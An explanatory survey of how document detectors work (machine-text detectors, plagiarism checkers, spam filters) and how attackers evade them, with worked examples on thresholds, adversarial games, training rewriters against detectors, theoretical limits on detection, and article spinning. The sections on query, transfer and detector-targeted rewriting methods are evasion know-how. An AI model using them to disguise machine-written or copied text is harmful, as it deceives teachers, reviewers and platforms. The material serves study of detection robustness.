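# Adversarial evasion of document detectors and the robustness of layered detection

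## What is a document detector, and what counts as evading one?

A document detector is a program that computes a numerical score for a text or file and flags it when the score passes a threshold that the operator chooses. Schools run detectors on essays to look for copying or machine writing, online platforms run them on posts and product reviews, and forensic analysts use them to find files that resemble known malicious ones. Someone trying to evade a detector aims to produce a document whose score doesn't pass the threshold.

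### Scores, thresholds and errors

Suppose a detector of machine-written text gives ten documents the invented scores below. A higher score means more machine-like, and the operator sets the threshold at 0.60.

| Document | Written by | Score | Flag at 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | machine | 0.95 | yes |
| B | machine | 0.85 | yes |
| C | human | 0.75 | yes |
| D | machine | 0.70 | yes |
| E | machine | 0.55 | no |
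| F | human | 0.50 | no |
| G | human | 0.40 | no |
| H | machine | 0.30 | no |
| I | human | 0.20 | no |
| J | human | 0.10 | no |

One of the five human documents scores above the threshold, so the false positive rate (FPR), the share of innocent documents that the detector flags, is 20%. The detector catches three of the five machine documents, so its detection rate is 60% and its miss rate is 40%. If the operator raises the threshold to 0.80, the detector no longer wrongly flags C, but it also misses D, and the detection rate falls to 40%.

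Another measure, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), is the probability that a random target document scores higher than a random innocent one. It doesn't depend on a chosen threshold. The five machine and five human documents in the table form 25 pairs. A and B outscore all five human documents, D and E outscore four each, and H outscores two. The machine document therefore scores higher in 20 of the 25 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.80. Chance is 0.5 and perfect separation is 1. Because AUROC averages over every possible threshold, it can hide how the detector performs at the one in use.

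False accusations are harmful, so researchers often fix the FPR at a low value and report the detection rate there, written TPR@1%FPR when the value is 1%. Five human documents are far too few to set an FPR that low. Shill and Nandi (2026), in *Attacking Only Half the Data*, set each threshold at the 99th percentile of the scores of half their human documents and checked it on the other half, where their nine detectors together flagged 1.1% of human texts in one collection and 0.9% in another. Other papers fix the FPR at 5% or 0.01%, so a detection rate is hard to interpret without knowing the FPR used.

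### Comparison with known documents

A plagiarism checker looks for passages that a document shares with a reference collection. A simple way to measure the overlap is to list every run of a few consecutive words in each text, then divide the number of distinct runs found in both texts by the number found in at least one. With runs of three words, "the cat sat on the mat" yields four, and so does "the cat lay on the mat". Changing one word in six removes three of the four matches and leaves only "on the mat", so the overlap is one run in seven, or about 0.14.

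For files, the same idea works on bytes. A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes completely if a single byte changes, so it finds only exact copies. A fuzzy hash can also match files that differ slightly. In *Approximate Matching*, Breitinger, Guttman and colleagues (2014) describe how a program first extracts features from each file and stores them as a compact "similarity digest", then compares two digests and outputs a score between 0 and 1. Some tools split the file wherever its content meets a fixed condition, so an insertion changes only the parts of the fingerprint that come from nearby pieces.

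The meaning of such a score depends on which features are compared. Breitinger and colleagues give the example of "ababa" and "cdcdc", which have the same pattern but no characters in common. The meaning also depends on the purpose of the comparison. Two versions of a report should resemble each other as wholes, but a search for a picture inside a disk image only has to determine whether the picture is there, and can ignore everything else on the disk. Tool builders usually set the threshold by experiment.

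Neither method works well on a passage that has been reworded but keeps its content. Embedding similarity is designed for that case. A neural network turns each text into a list of numbers, placing texts with similar meanings close together. The detector then compares two texts by taking the cosine of the angle between their lists. It multiplies the lists entry by entry, adds the products and divides the sum by the product of the two vector lengths. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), the result is 24/25, or 0.96. The cosine is 1 when the lists point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

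A freshly generated essay usually has no source in any collection to compare it with. A detector of machine writing therefore has to work from the text alone, unless the generator left a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that someone with the key can test for.

### Likelihood-based detectors

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). *Glimpse* (2024), a method for running probability-based detectors on closed commercial models, gives an example in which the probabilities after "President" are 0.37 for "Joe", 0.24 for "Biden" and 0.11 for "Donald". The negative natural logarithm of a token's probability measures how surprising the token is, about 1.0 for "Joe" and 2.2 for "Donald". The average of these values over a whole text is the text's log-perplexity. Language models favour probable words,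 so their output tends to have a low log-perplexity. People choose words to suit what they mean, and use improbable ones more often.

Perplexity alone makes a poor detector, because it also depends on the prompt, which the detector's operator rarely has. Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, call this the capybara problem. They asked GPT-4 for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist, and the result had a higher perplexity than the average human text because those two words rarely appear together. Their detector, Binoculars, corrects for this by using a second language model. It divides the text's log-perplexity by its "cross-perplexity", which measures how surprising one model's predictions at the same positions are to the other model. An odd subject raises both numbers, so its effect largely cancels out. Low scores indicate machine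 text, and the capybara passage scored 0.73, below the threshold of 0.901.

Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Fast-DetectGPT*, set out to cut the computing cost of an earlier detector, DetectGPT, which has to score around a hundred slightly rewritten versions of every text. They instead compare each word with the alternatives that a model could have put in its place. Their score is

score = (log p(x) − μ) / σ

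where log p(x) is the log-probability of the passage, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the log-probability that one would get by drawing a fresh word at every position, with the preceding text held fixed.

In a toy example, the model gives one word probability 1/2 and two others probability 1/4 each at every position. The log-probabilities are −0.69 and −1.39, with a mean of −1.04 and a standard deviation of 0.35, so the top word lies one standard deviation above the mean and the others one below. Over nine words, the standard deviation of the total log-probability is only three times as large, because it grows with the square root of the length. A passage that uses the top word all nine times therefore scores 9/3 = 3, while one that uses it five times scores (5 − 4)/3, or about 0.3. Bao and colleagues found similar scores for real texts, around 3 for machine passages and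 close to 0 for human ones.

Two weaknesses follow from this arithmetic. The first is that shorter texts provide less evidence. When Shill and Nandi cut texts to 50 words, Fast-DetectGPT's detection rate at 1% FPR fell from 72% to 32%. The second is that the method depends on generators that favor the words the scoring model rates most probable. A generator that drew its words in exact proportion to the scoring model's probabilities would average a score of zero. Binoculars seems to share this dependence. In Shill and Nandi's tests, it separated ChatGPT's text from human text perfectly (AUROC 1.000) but did worse than chance (0.430) on text that MPT, an older model, generated by random sampling.

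### Trained classifiers

Developers build a trained classifier by collecting texts that they know to be human or machine-written and adjusting a model, often a small language model such as RoBERTa, until its output separates the two groups. The classifier may learn style and word choice, or it may learn accidental patterns in how the developers assembled the collection. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (Kirichenko, 2026), a study of 1,882 Russian documents, reports a median AUROC of 1.0 from a single feature, the label for each document's source.

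These classifiers can outperform likelihood-based detectors, which need no training, even on unfamiliar data, though not on every kind of text. The usual worry is that they do well on texts like their training examples and badly elsewhere. In *SPADE*, Jiang, Schwab and Li (2026) trained several classifiers on one collection and tested them, alongside likelihood-based detectors, on two others, EvoBench and RAID. At a 5% false positive rate, RoBERTa caught 63% of the machine texts in EvoBench and 49% in RAID, compared with 33% and 37% for Binoculars and 30% and 25% for Fast-DetectGPT. On EvoBench's short "harmful" texts, RoBERTa caught 76% and Binoculars 7%, but on the biomedical texts RoBERTa caught only 27%, while a plain average of log-probabilities caught 62%.

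The two kinds overlap. Jiang and colleagues propose SPADE, a detector that learns two "soft prompts", one from human texts and one from machine texts. A soft prompt is a string of numbers that takes the place of a written instruction. SPADE then measures which prompt makes the document more probable under an ordinary language model. It caught 93% of machine texts in EvoBench and 84% in RAID.

Such figures do not reliably carry over from one study to another. Shill and Nandi also drew on RAID, but in their study Binoculars detected 74% of machine texts at 1% FPR, twice the detection rate that Jiang and colleagues report at a more lenient threshold. The two teams sampled different documents and generators, and those choices can evidently affect the detection rate more than which detector is used.

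### The attacker's problem

An attacker starts with a document x that a detector would flag. For a score where high means suspicious, with threshold t, the attacker looks for a changed document x′ such that

score(x′) < t, and x′ still serves the purpose of x.

Without the second condition, evasion is easy. Hans and colleagues ran random strings of tokens through Binoculars and got an average score of about 1.35, which is further to the human side than the average for human writing, around 1. But a random string can't be handed in as an essay, because an essay has to answer the question. Similarly, a copied passage has to keep the original's content, and a malicious file has to run.

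The US standards agency NIST (2025) classifies this kind of attack on machine-learning systems as evasion. It treats these requirements as the main thing that sets text and software apart from images. An attacker can shift a pixel's colour too slightly for anyone to notice, but words can't be changed in such small steps, and every replacement has to preserve the meaning.

The attacker may change the generator or its instructions instead of editing the finished document, but this does not always help. When Hans and colleagues told a model to write like a pirate, the Binoculars detector's miss rate rose by only one percentage point.

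The difficulty of the search depends on what the attacker can see. Someone with full access to the detector's internals, a "white-box" attacker in NIST's terms, can calculate which change will lower the score most. Almost anyone can have this access to Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT, since their code is public and only the operator's threshold might remain secret. An attacker who sees only scores can still try one change after another and keep those that lower the score. An attacker who sees only verdicts learns less, because a change that brings the document halfway to the threshold looks the same as one that does nothing. Many "gray-box" cases fall between full access and seeing only outputs, such as an attacker who knows the detector's design but not its parameters.

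An attacker with no access to the target detector can build or borrow a substitute, evade that, and rely on transfer, which is when an attack also works against a detector it wasn't designed for. According to NIST, this works because different models often learn overlapping boundaries between their classes. Researchers got past the security company Proofpoint's email protection using a substitute model they had trained.

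How many tries an attacker gets also matters. According to NIST, recent attacks that see only a classifier's outputs typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. A program with a copy of the detector on the same computer can easily make that many, but a student who submits an essay once and hears back a week later can't.

The hardest test of a detector is an adaptive attacker, who knows of the defence or can query it, and optimises against it. NIST describes a history of defences that withstood weak attacks but failed against stronger ones, including 13 that one team circumvented. Hans and colleagues explicitly give no guarantee for Binoculars against a motivated adversary. Attackers outside the laboratory may need less effort, however. Investigators found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 web pages for which a commercial phishing detector had given uncertain results. The attackers had used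 simple tricks such as cropping, masking and blurring images.

### Evasion and ordinary editing

Evasion is a change someone makes to a document to avoid having it flagged. A detector's score does not measure that intention or, strictly speaking, authorship. Kirichenko argues that origin is a property of the process that produced a text and cannot be observed in the text itself. Binoculars estimates how likely a similar language model would be to produce a text, not who wrote it. It gives the US Constitution, which language models have largely memorised, a score of 0.76, well within the machine range.

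Edits made for innocent reasons can change a detector's score, but not all of them do. Hans and colleagues compared essays by learners of English with grammar-corrected versions, and the detector Binoculars classified 99.67% of each set correctly. Shill and Nandi cite work by Saha and Feizi in which an older detector, GLTR, flagged 6.8% of human texts before light polishing by a language model and 40.9% afterward. Kirichenko's review includes a study of about 6,500 texts in which editing by human experts made machine writing less likely to be detected.

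Shill and Nandi also count invisible characters among the routine changes that human text undergoes. When they inserted such characters into human-written documents, a detector based on average log-probability flagged 98% of the documents at a threshold meant to flag 1%. However, they inserted the characters so densely that no three-character sequence of the original survived. A stray character from copying and pasting would presumably have a much smaller effect.

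Kirichenko tested the effect of writing conditions directly by giving the same models the same tasks in different wordings. The wording shifted the scores of all four detection procedures, three toward human and one toward machine. One wording told the model to avoid typical features of machine text, which is close to a request for evasion, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of innocent conditions. A cleaner test changed only the formatting. Removing the emphasis marks left the text itself unchanged but altered which lines the software treated as headings, and it turned a confident machine verdict into a human one for every model to which the test applied. A study that counted only changed verdicts would record this as a successful evasion.

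## How can the contest between generator and detector be modelled as a game?

In mathematics, a game consists of players, the moves open to each, an order of play and a payoff for every combination of moves. Here the players are the detector's operator, who chooses a scoring rule and a threshold, and the attacker, who chooses how to change each document or the generator that produces it. The operator loses when a target document gets through, and often loses more when the detector flags an innocent one. The attacker gains when a document gets through, but changes reduce the attacker's payoff because they take effort or make the document worse. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices where neither player can get a better payoff by changing only their own.

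### A spam filter that expects disguises

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) models the contest between a spam filter and a spammer as a game. The filter uses naive Bayes, which adds a fixed amount to a message's score for each word, equal to the logarithm of how many times more likely the word is in spam than in legitimate mail. "Free" might raise the score and "meeting" might lower it. The spammer knows exactly how the filter works. In the simplest version, the spammer can only add words, and loses 1 unit of utility for each word added and gains 20 for each message that gets through.

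Suppose a message scores 4 points above the threshold, and each of the most innocent-looking words lowers the score by half a point. Adding eight of these words gets the message through at a cost of 8, leaving a profit of 12. A message 12 points above the threshold would need 24 extra words, which would cost more than delivery is worth, so the spammer sends it unchanged.

The operator then builds a new filter that accounts for this plan. For each incoming message, the filter adds up the probabilities of all the spam that the spammer would have turned into that message. A message that scores just under the old threshold and contains several unusually innocent words becomes suspect, because much disguised spam would look like that.

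Dalvi and colleagues tested this on 481 spam and 2,412 legitimate messages, counting a false positive as ten times as bad as a miss. The ordinary filter missed 94 spam messages before the attack and all 481 after. The new filter missed 93 and flagged no legitimate mail. When the spammer could only swap words for synonyms, the ordinary filter missed 408 messages and the new one missed 164.

This recovery depends on the spammer behaving as predicted. The new filter treats a message as innocent if it looks like obvious spam that could easily have been disguised, on the assumption that a real spammer would have disguised it. Dalvi and colleagues count this as a benefit because it lets through legitimate messages that happen to look like spam. But the same rule would also let through real spam that a spammer hadn't bothered to disguise.

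They proved that an equilibrium exists when every permitted change has the same cost, but finding it requires the probability of every possible message. In practice they had the players take turns, and the game never settled. The spammer added words typical of legitimate mail to so much spam that the retrained filter stopped counting them as evidence of legitimacy. The spammer then dropped those words, so they became evidence of legitimacy again, and the filter's payoff alternated between two values.

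In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek called it unrealistic to assume that the attacker knows the filter perfectly. Their attacker must first learn about the filter, but they found efficient ways to do this for linear filters, which add up weighted features as naive Bayes does. Against such filters, assuming perfect knowledge may not exaggerate the threat by much.

### Committing to a detector first

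*Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems* (Brückner and Scheffer, 2011) sets a fixed order of play. The operator commits to a filter, anticipating how the attacker will respond, and the attacker sees the filter and responds. Economists call this a Stackelberg game. The model suits detectors with public code, such as Binoculars.

Brückner and Scheffer compare this model with two older ones. In worst-case play, the attacker tries to harm the operator as much as possible. This assumption is often too pessimistic, because a fraudster wants profit and the operator's losses are only a side effect. In simultaneous play, both sides choose without seeing the other's choice and aim for a Nash equilibrium. Playing the equilibrium protects the operator only if there is a single equilibrium, the attacker also plays it, and the attacker has no information about the filter. The last condition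 fails if the attacker can probe the filter.

The simplest version of their game has an exact solution. Write a document as a list of numbers x and the filter's score as w·x, which multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. The attacker picks a new list x′ that minimises

w·x′ + (ρ/2) × (squared distance between x′ and x)

where ρ is the price of making changes. Setting the derivative to zero gives x′ = x − w/ρ. The attacker moves the document straight against the filter's weights, and the score falls by the squared length of w divided by ρ. With weights (3, 4) and ρ = 50, the fall is 25/50, or 0.5. Doubling the weights doubles the gap in score between any two documents but quadruples what the attacker gains. An operator who foresees this avoids large weights and leaves a wider safety margin on the spam side of the threshold than on the other.

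In a related version, Brückner and Scheffer counted the edits that the model predicts. With the lowest penalty for editing they tried, the average spam message gained 14.6 words and lost 17.6. With a penalty 256 times as high, it gained 0.8 and lost 0.9. Legitimate messages barely changed even with the lowest penalty, because their senders and the operator want the same thing.

They also trained filters on 400 older emails and tested them on later mail from four collections. In 80 comparisons, their best Stackelberg filter did significantly better than ordinary logistic regression 57 times and significantly worse 5 times. Compared with a filter designed for simultaneous play, it did significantly better 16 times and significantly worse 14 times. Expecting an attacker clearly helped, but the assumed order of play made little difference. However, the tests used spam that had changed over the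 years, and no spammer had seen the filter and adapted to it. On a collection that covered only about three months, the advantage over logistic regression was slight.

### Generators trained against a detector

In a generative adversarial network, the attacker changes the generator instead of individual documents. Engineers alternate between training two neural networks, one to generate samples and the other to distinguish them from real ones. The two networks play a zero-sum game, in which any gain for one is an equal loss for the other.

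Let h(x) be the probability that human writers produce text x, and m(x) the probability that the generator does. If both sources are equally common, the best possible detector gives each text the score m(x) / (m(x) + h(x)), which is the probability that the text came from the generator. The generator's best strategy is to match human writing exactly, so that m(x) = h(x) and every text scores 1/2. Neither side can then improve, so this is an equilibrium, and the detector does no better than chance. Schnell (2026) makes the same point without game theory in *Who Wrote This?*, stating that no detector can beat chance if two sources have identical distributions.

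The argument assumes that the generator can copy any distribution and that training reaches the equilibrium. Alternating training can cycle instead of converging, as the spam game did. Public contests let both sides adapt but stop well short of equilibrium. For instance, *Team DArgk at the 2026 ELOQUENT lab* (2026) describes how the lab's entrants generated text to evade unseen detectors from another contest, PAN 2026.

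### The attacker's best reply

An attacker with a language model usually wants texts that score low on one detector while staying close to the model's normal output, which is fluent and on topic. This is a narrower aim than matching all human writing. *MASH* (Gu, Li and Hu, 2026), a paper on training a rewriting model to evade detectors, uses an exact formula for the attacker's best reply, which it credits to Rafailov and colleagues.

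Let p(x) be the model's old probability of producing text x, q(x) its new probability, and D(x) the detector's score, between 0 and 1. The attacker chooses q to maximise

C × (average of 1 − D) − b × KL(q, p)

where C is the value of evading the detector and b is the price of departing from normal writing. KL(q, p) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(q(x)/p(x)) over texts drawn from q. It is zero when q and p are the same and positive otherwise.

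Both parts are averages over texts drawn from q, so they combine into one:

−b × average of log[ q(x) / (p(x) × exp((C/b)(1 − D(x)))) ]

The expression under q(x) would be a probability distribution if it added up to 1 over all texts. Call its actual total Z, and let q\*(x) be the expression divided by Z. The attacker's payoff then equals b log Z − b × KL(q, q\*). The attacker can't affect the first term, and the second is never positive. The payoff is therefore highest when q equals q\*:

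new probability of x = p(x) × exp((C/b)(1 − D(x))) / Z

Suppose the model is equally likely to produce either of two rewrites, which the detector scores at 0.9 and 0.1. With C/b = 5, the formula multiplies their probabilities by exp(0.5), or about 1.65, and exp(4.5), or about 90. Dividing each product by their total gives probabilities of about 2% for the first rewrite and 98% for the second. The results for other values of C/b are as follows.

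| C/b | Rewrite scored 0.9 | Rewrite scored 0.1 | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0.50 |
| 1 | 31% | 69% | 0.35 |
| 5 | 2% | 98% | 0.11 |
| 10 | 0.03% | 99.97% | 0.10 |

The old probabilities matter as much as the scores. If the low-scoring rewrite had started at one in a thousand, C/b = 5 would have raised it to only about 5%. A text that the model could never produce stays at zero whatever the reward. Gu and colleagues extend this to texts with "negligible" probability, and conclude that a model needs training in human style before training against the detector. Their conclusion follows from the formula only when the probability is exactly zero. At C/b = 20, a one-in-a-million rewrite would rise to about 90%. They may still be right in practice, because a model that learns from its own samples would hardly ever produce such a text to learn from.

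Gu and colleagues also describe the best reply as moving toward human writing as the detector characterises it, but the formula includes only the detector's score, not human writing itself. If the detector gives low scores to odd or clumsy text, the attacker's model will produce more of it, limited only by the penalty b. The best reply is human writing in one special case. This requires the ideal detector, with D = p/(p + h), an attacker's reward of log((1 − D)/D) instead of 1 − D, and C equal to b. The reward is then log(h/p), and multiplying p by the exponential of the reward gives h, the equilibrium of the generative adversarial network.

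### A limit on every detector

The generator's best reply depends on the particular detector. A different calculation uses the overlap between human and machine writing to find a limit on how well any detector can perform.

The usual measure of the difference between the two distributions is total variation distance (TV), which is half the sum of the absolute differences between h(x) and m(x) over every possible text x. TV is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no text in common.

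In an invented example, the only possible essays are X, Y and Z. Human writers and two generators, Alpha and Beta, produce them at these rates.

| Source | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human writers | 20% | 80% | 0% |
| Alpha | 0% | 80% | 20% |
| Beta | 40% | 60% | 0% |

Alpha differs from the human writers by 20 points on X and 20 on Z, and Beta by 20 points on X and 20 on Y, so each has a total variation distance of 0.2 from them.

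At any threshold, a detector flags some set of texts. The share of machine texts in that set can exceed the share of human texts by at most TV, so

detection rate ≤ FPR + TV

and of course it can't exceed 100%. AUROC is the area under the curve of detection rate against FPR. The highest curve that this inequality allows leaves out only a triangle with two sides of length 1 − TV, so the area is at most 1 − (1 − TV)²/2. Multiplied out, this is the bound that Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, proved:

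AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

For TV = 0.2, that is 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68, and for TV = 0.5, it is 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.125 = 0.875. The table adds the lowest possible average error when human and machine texts are equally common, which Schnell gives as (1 − TV)/2.

| TV | Highest AUROC | Highest detection rate at 1% FPR | Lowest average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 21% | 40% |
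| 0.5 | 0.875 | 51% | 25% |
| 0.89 | 0.994 | 90% | 5.5% |

A school can catch 90% of machine essays while flagging 1% of human ones only if the total variation distance between human and machine writing is at least 0.89, which means that the two distributions overlap by no more than 11%.

These figures are ceilings, and even the best detector may fall well short of them. Sadasivan and colleagues showed that some pairs of distributions reach the AUROC limit, and Alpha and the human writers are such a pair. A detector can flag every Z, which no human writes, plus one Y in eighty at random. It then flags 1% of human essays and 21% of Alpha's. Against Beta, the best strategy at 1% FPR is to flag one X in twenty, which catches 2% of Beta's essays. The best possible AUROC is 0.68 for Alpha and 0.60 for Beta, counting ties as half. TV doesn't distinguish between Alpha, which sometimes writes something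 no person would, and Beta, which writes the same kinds of essay as people but in different proportions.

### Will the distance shrink?

The bound holds for any two distributions. To conclude that detection will keep getting harder, Sadasivan and colleagues must also assume that better language models have a smaller total variation distance (TV) from human writing. They acknowledge that nobody can measure this distance directly, because there are too many possible texts, and offer two indirect tests.

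In one, they invented a simple language with texts three tokens long, so that they could calculate TV exactly, and found that larger neural networks matched the language more closely. In the other, they sorted all tokens into five groups, kept only the group labels, and compared human web text with the output of four sizes of GPT-2, a model from 2019. TV fell as the model grew. But merging tokens can only hide differences, so these estimates are lower limits on the real TV and could fall while the real TV stayed the same.

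Ganie (2025), in *Uncertainty in Authorship*, argues that perfect detection is mathematically impossible. The argument relies on Pinsker's inequality, by which TV is at most the square root of half the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Since language models learn by reducing that divergence from human text, Ganie expects TV to approach zero. The inequality is correct but weak for long texts, because the divergence adds up over the tokens. If each token of a 300-token essay contributes 0.01, the total is 3 and the upper bound on TV is about 1.22, which is uninformative because TV can't exceed 1. Developers also train chatbots further to be helpful and follow instructions, which can move their writing away from average human text. Ganie's impossibility result therefore holds if machine writing converges on human writing, but the paper doesn't establish that it will. The paper's analogy with Heisenberg's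 uncertainty principle in physics adds no evidence for this.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues object that the true TV is close to 1, which makes the bound useless. Computers pick words using pseudorandom numbers calculated from a starting value called a seed, so the texts a model can actually produce are a tiny fraction of all possible texts, and a person would almost never write one of them. Sadasivan and colleagues reply that a detector would have to work out the seed to exploit this, which no practical program could do if the attacker chose it at random. The bound therefore still holds, with a negligible correction, for any detector that runs in a reasonable time.

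A watermark is different because the key holder can test for it with little computation. Sadasivan and colleagues note that adding a watermark can increase the total variation distance between human and machine text, but someone who paraphrases the text can reduce it again.

### Many texts from one source

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, accept the bound but argue that it is too pessimistic because it covers a single text. An investigator who suspects that a social media account is a bot can read hundreds of its posts. If the posts are independent and come from one source, the TV between collections of posts rises toward 1 as the collections grow, however small the TV for one post is, as long as it isn't zero.

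A detector that reads ten of Alpha's essays and flags the source if it finds any Z catches Alpha 89% of the time, compared with 20% for one essay, and never flags a human. Detecting Beta takes more essays. A detector that reads 50 essays and flags any source with 18 or more Xs catches Beta about 76% of the time and flags about 0.6% of human writers.

Chakraborty and colleagues calculate that the number of texts needed grows in proportion to 1/TV², so a generator half as far from human writing requires four times as many. This rate holds for generators like Beta, but for those like Alpha, which produce some text that no human writes, the number grows only in proportion to 1/TV. Chakraborty and colleagues also write that a detector based on the ratio of m(x) to h(x) reaches the AUROC limit for any two distributions. That detector is the best possible, but it does not reach the limit for Beta.

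Their experiments support the general trend better than the size of the effect. With more text, the AUROC of OpenAI's detectors and the commercial detector ZeroGPT rose from around 0.5 to 0.9. Automatic paraphrasing lowered performance by about 15%, but it still improved with length. They also estimated that the best possible AUROC rises from 0.58 for single words to 0.97 for runs of six words. That estimate is doubtful because they had only about 500 passages of each kind. Most six-word runs would occur just once in such a small sample, so even two sets of human passages would look almost completely different.

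In another test, giving a simple classifier two texts from the same source instead of one raised its AUROC from 0.73 to 0.97. The gain seems too large to come from the second text alone. If the scores were normally distributed, doubling the evidence would raise the AUROC from 0.73 to about 0.81. Perhaps the single-text classifier made poor use of its input.

Sadasivan and colleagues object that the extra texts are often unavailable or not independent. A teacher can't, for example, ask a student to write the same assignment twenty times. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023), a survey of the dispute, makes a similar distinction. Anyone can prompt a chatbot again or collect more posts from a bot, but a class hands in a fixed set of essays.

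Each added paragraph of an essay gives a detector less evidence than a separate essay would, because paragraphs of one essay share a topic and an author. *Advancing Machine-Generated Text Detection from an Easy to Hard Supervision Perspective* (2025) leaves out this dependence, giving limits for TV in a long text by treating it as independent short texts joined together. Chakraborty and colleagues extend their result to related passages and show that the number of passages needed rises with how strongly they are related and how many share a topic. Schnell notes that extra text can't make the best possible detector worse, but its error need not shrink to zero without further assumptions about how the texts differ.

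An attacker can also weaken the effect by mixing human and generated posts. If a person writes a random half of an account's posts, the TV per post halves, and an investigator facing a generator like Beta would need about four times as many posts.

Schnell points out that the two results are compatible. Sadasivan and colleagues describe what happens as the distributions move closer together, while Chakraborty and colleagues describe how much evidence any remaining difference can provide.

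### From the limits to working detectors

Neither result predicts how well a detector will perform today, because nobody knows the TV between current models and human writers. That TV also has no single value. Schnell observes that human writing has no one distribution, since a schoolchild in an exam and a novelist on a fifteenth draft write differently. A model's distribution also changes with its version, prompt and settings.

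Schnell cites a 2023 experiment in which Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 English essays by non-native speakers. The detectors flagged 61.3% of the essays on average, but only 11.6% after ChatGPT enriched their vocabulary. Another team built detectors specifically for essays from the Graduate Record Examination, an admissions test, and reported almost perfect separation of human essays from ChatGPT's, with no disadvantage for non-native writers. The results depended on both the writers and the detector. Sadasivan and colleagues infer from their bound that if a model writes like a particular group of people, a detector must either flag many of that group or miss much of the model's output.

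The inequality is more informative as a lower bound on TV. Since the detection rate can't exceed FPR + TV, TV must be at least as large as any detector's detection rate minus its FPR. Gu and colleagues tested two commercial detectors on unaltered texts. Writer caught 98% of machine-written essays and flagged no human ones, which puts TV at about 0.98 for those essays, or somewhat lower given the small sample. The essays came from older models such as GPT-3.5, and newer ones may be closer to human writing. On scientific and technical papers, Writer caught 58%, again with no false positives. That could mean that human and machine papers overlap more, or that Writer handles them badly, and we can't tell which from the bound. The other detector, Scribbr, caught only 54% of the machine-written essays. Since TV for the essays is near 0.98, almost all of those misses were failures of the detector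 rather than a result of overlap.

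## Why can a single similarity score be fooled?

A similarity score reduces the comparison of two documents to one number, so many different documents must share the same score. A vocabulary of 1,000 words yields 10³⁰ possible ten-word sequences, while a score between 0 and 1, rounded to two decimal places, has only 101 possible values. Most of those sequences are gibberish and useless to an attacker. But when documents that would serve the attacker equally well get very different scores, the attacker can pick one that passes.

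A score of the form w·x, like the filters in the spam games, can leave an attacker a lot of room. A change to the document affects the score only through the part of the change that points along the weights. The part at right angles to them has no effect. For example, with two features weighted 3 and 4, raising the first by 4 and lowering the second by 3 adds 12 and subtracts 12, so the score stays the same. With 100 features, an attacker can therefore lower the score by moving in one direction and use the other 99 to repair the damage to the document.

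A similarity score can fall even though nothing important has changed, which lets a disguised copy through. It can also stay high when two documents differ in meaning or are unrelated, which puts an innocent author under suspicion. To avoid both errors, a score would have to depend only on the fact the operator cares about. For a plagiarism checker, that fact is whether one author copied from another, which, like authorship, can't be read directly from the documents.

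### How a spinner removes every match

Article spinning automatically replaces words in a copied text with synonyms so that the copy looks new. Cabanac, Labbé and Magazinov (2021), in *Tortured phrases*, ran the proverb "The road to hell is paved with good intentions" through Spinbot, a free online spinner. One result was "The way to damnation is cleared with sincere goals." Each sentence contains seven runs of three consecutive words, and no run appears in both, so a similarity score that counts shared three-word runs would be zero.

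| Original | Reworded |
|---|---|
| the road to | the way to |
| road to hell | way to damnation |
| to hell is | to damnation is |
| hell is paved | damnation is cleared |
| is paved with | is cleared with |
| paved with good | cleared with sincere |
| with good intentions | with sincere goals |

An exact copy would share all seven runs with the original and score 1. The reworded sentence shares none and scores 0, the same as a sentence on a different subject.

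A three-word run matches only if all three words are unchanged. Spinbot changed five of the nine words, but changing only the third, sixth and ninth would also have removed every match. A checker that looks for ten-word runs is easier to defeat, because changing every tenth word is enough. Matches on single words are harder to remove. The two sentences share four of their 14 distinct words, an overlap of 0.29, but those four are "the", "to", "is" and "with", which occur in almost any English text and are not evidence of copying.

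### Tortured phrases

Cabanac and colleagues noticed the effects of spinning while reading recent scientific papers. They found what they called tortured phrases, such as "counterfeit consciousness" in place of "artificial intelligence" and "arbitrary timberland" in place of "random forest", a machine-learning method. When they entered the correct terms into Spinbot, it produced the same odd synonyms. The phrases were most concentrated in *Microprocessors and Microsystems*, an Elsevier journal that they estimated had accepted around 500 questionable articles.

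The researchers didn't run the papers through a plagiarism checker, so they have only indirect evidence that the papers' authors wanted to evade one. The evidence is fairly strong in one case, where the related work section consisted of reworded abstracts from papers in the reference list. One abstract reported five accuracy figures for a program that sorts Turkish tweets. The reworded version garbled the surrounding sentences but kept all five figures to the second decimal place, so a checker that compared only numbers would have found the source.

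Spinning is cheap. Spinbot rewrote up to 10,000 characters at a time for free, and a bulk buyer paid 0.4 cents per credit. The main drawback is that spinning distorts the meaning. In the same paper, the delivery company UPS became "Uninterruptible Power Supply", and CNN, short for convolutional neural network, became "Cable News Network". Such a paper is worthless to anyone who wants to learn from it, but it still serves an author who only needed a publication, provided the reviewers didn't read closely.

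The rewording that hid the copying also made the text easier for a different kind of detector to flag. Cabanac and colleagues tested passages with a classifier that OpenAI had built to recognise text from GPT-2. Three original passages scored 0.02%, 0.22% and 3.5%, and their reworded versions scored 59%, 97% and 88%. But the classifier was unreliable. A passage full of tortured phrases in another paper scored only 1.5%. And of 50 Chinese abstracts that the team translated with Google Translate, 36% scored 90% or higher, compared with 3% of a large sample of Elsevier abstracts. Honest authors who rely on translation software could easily have come under suspicion.

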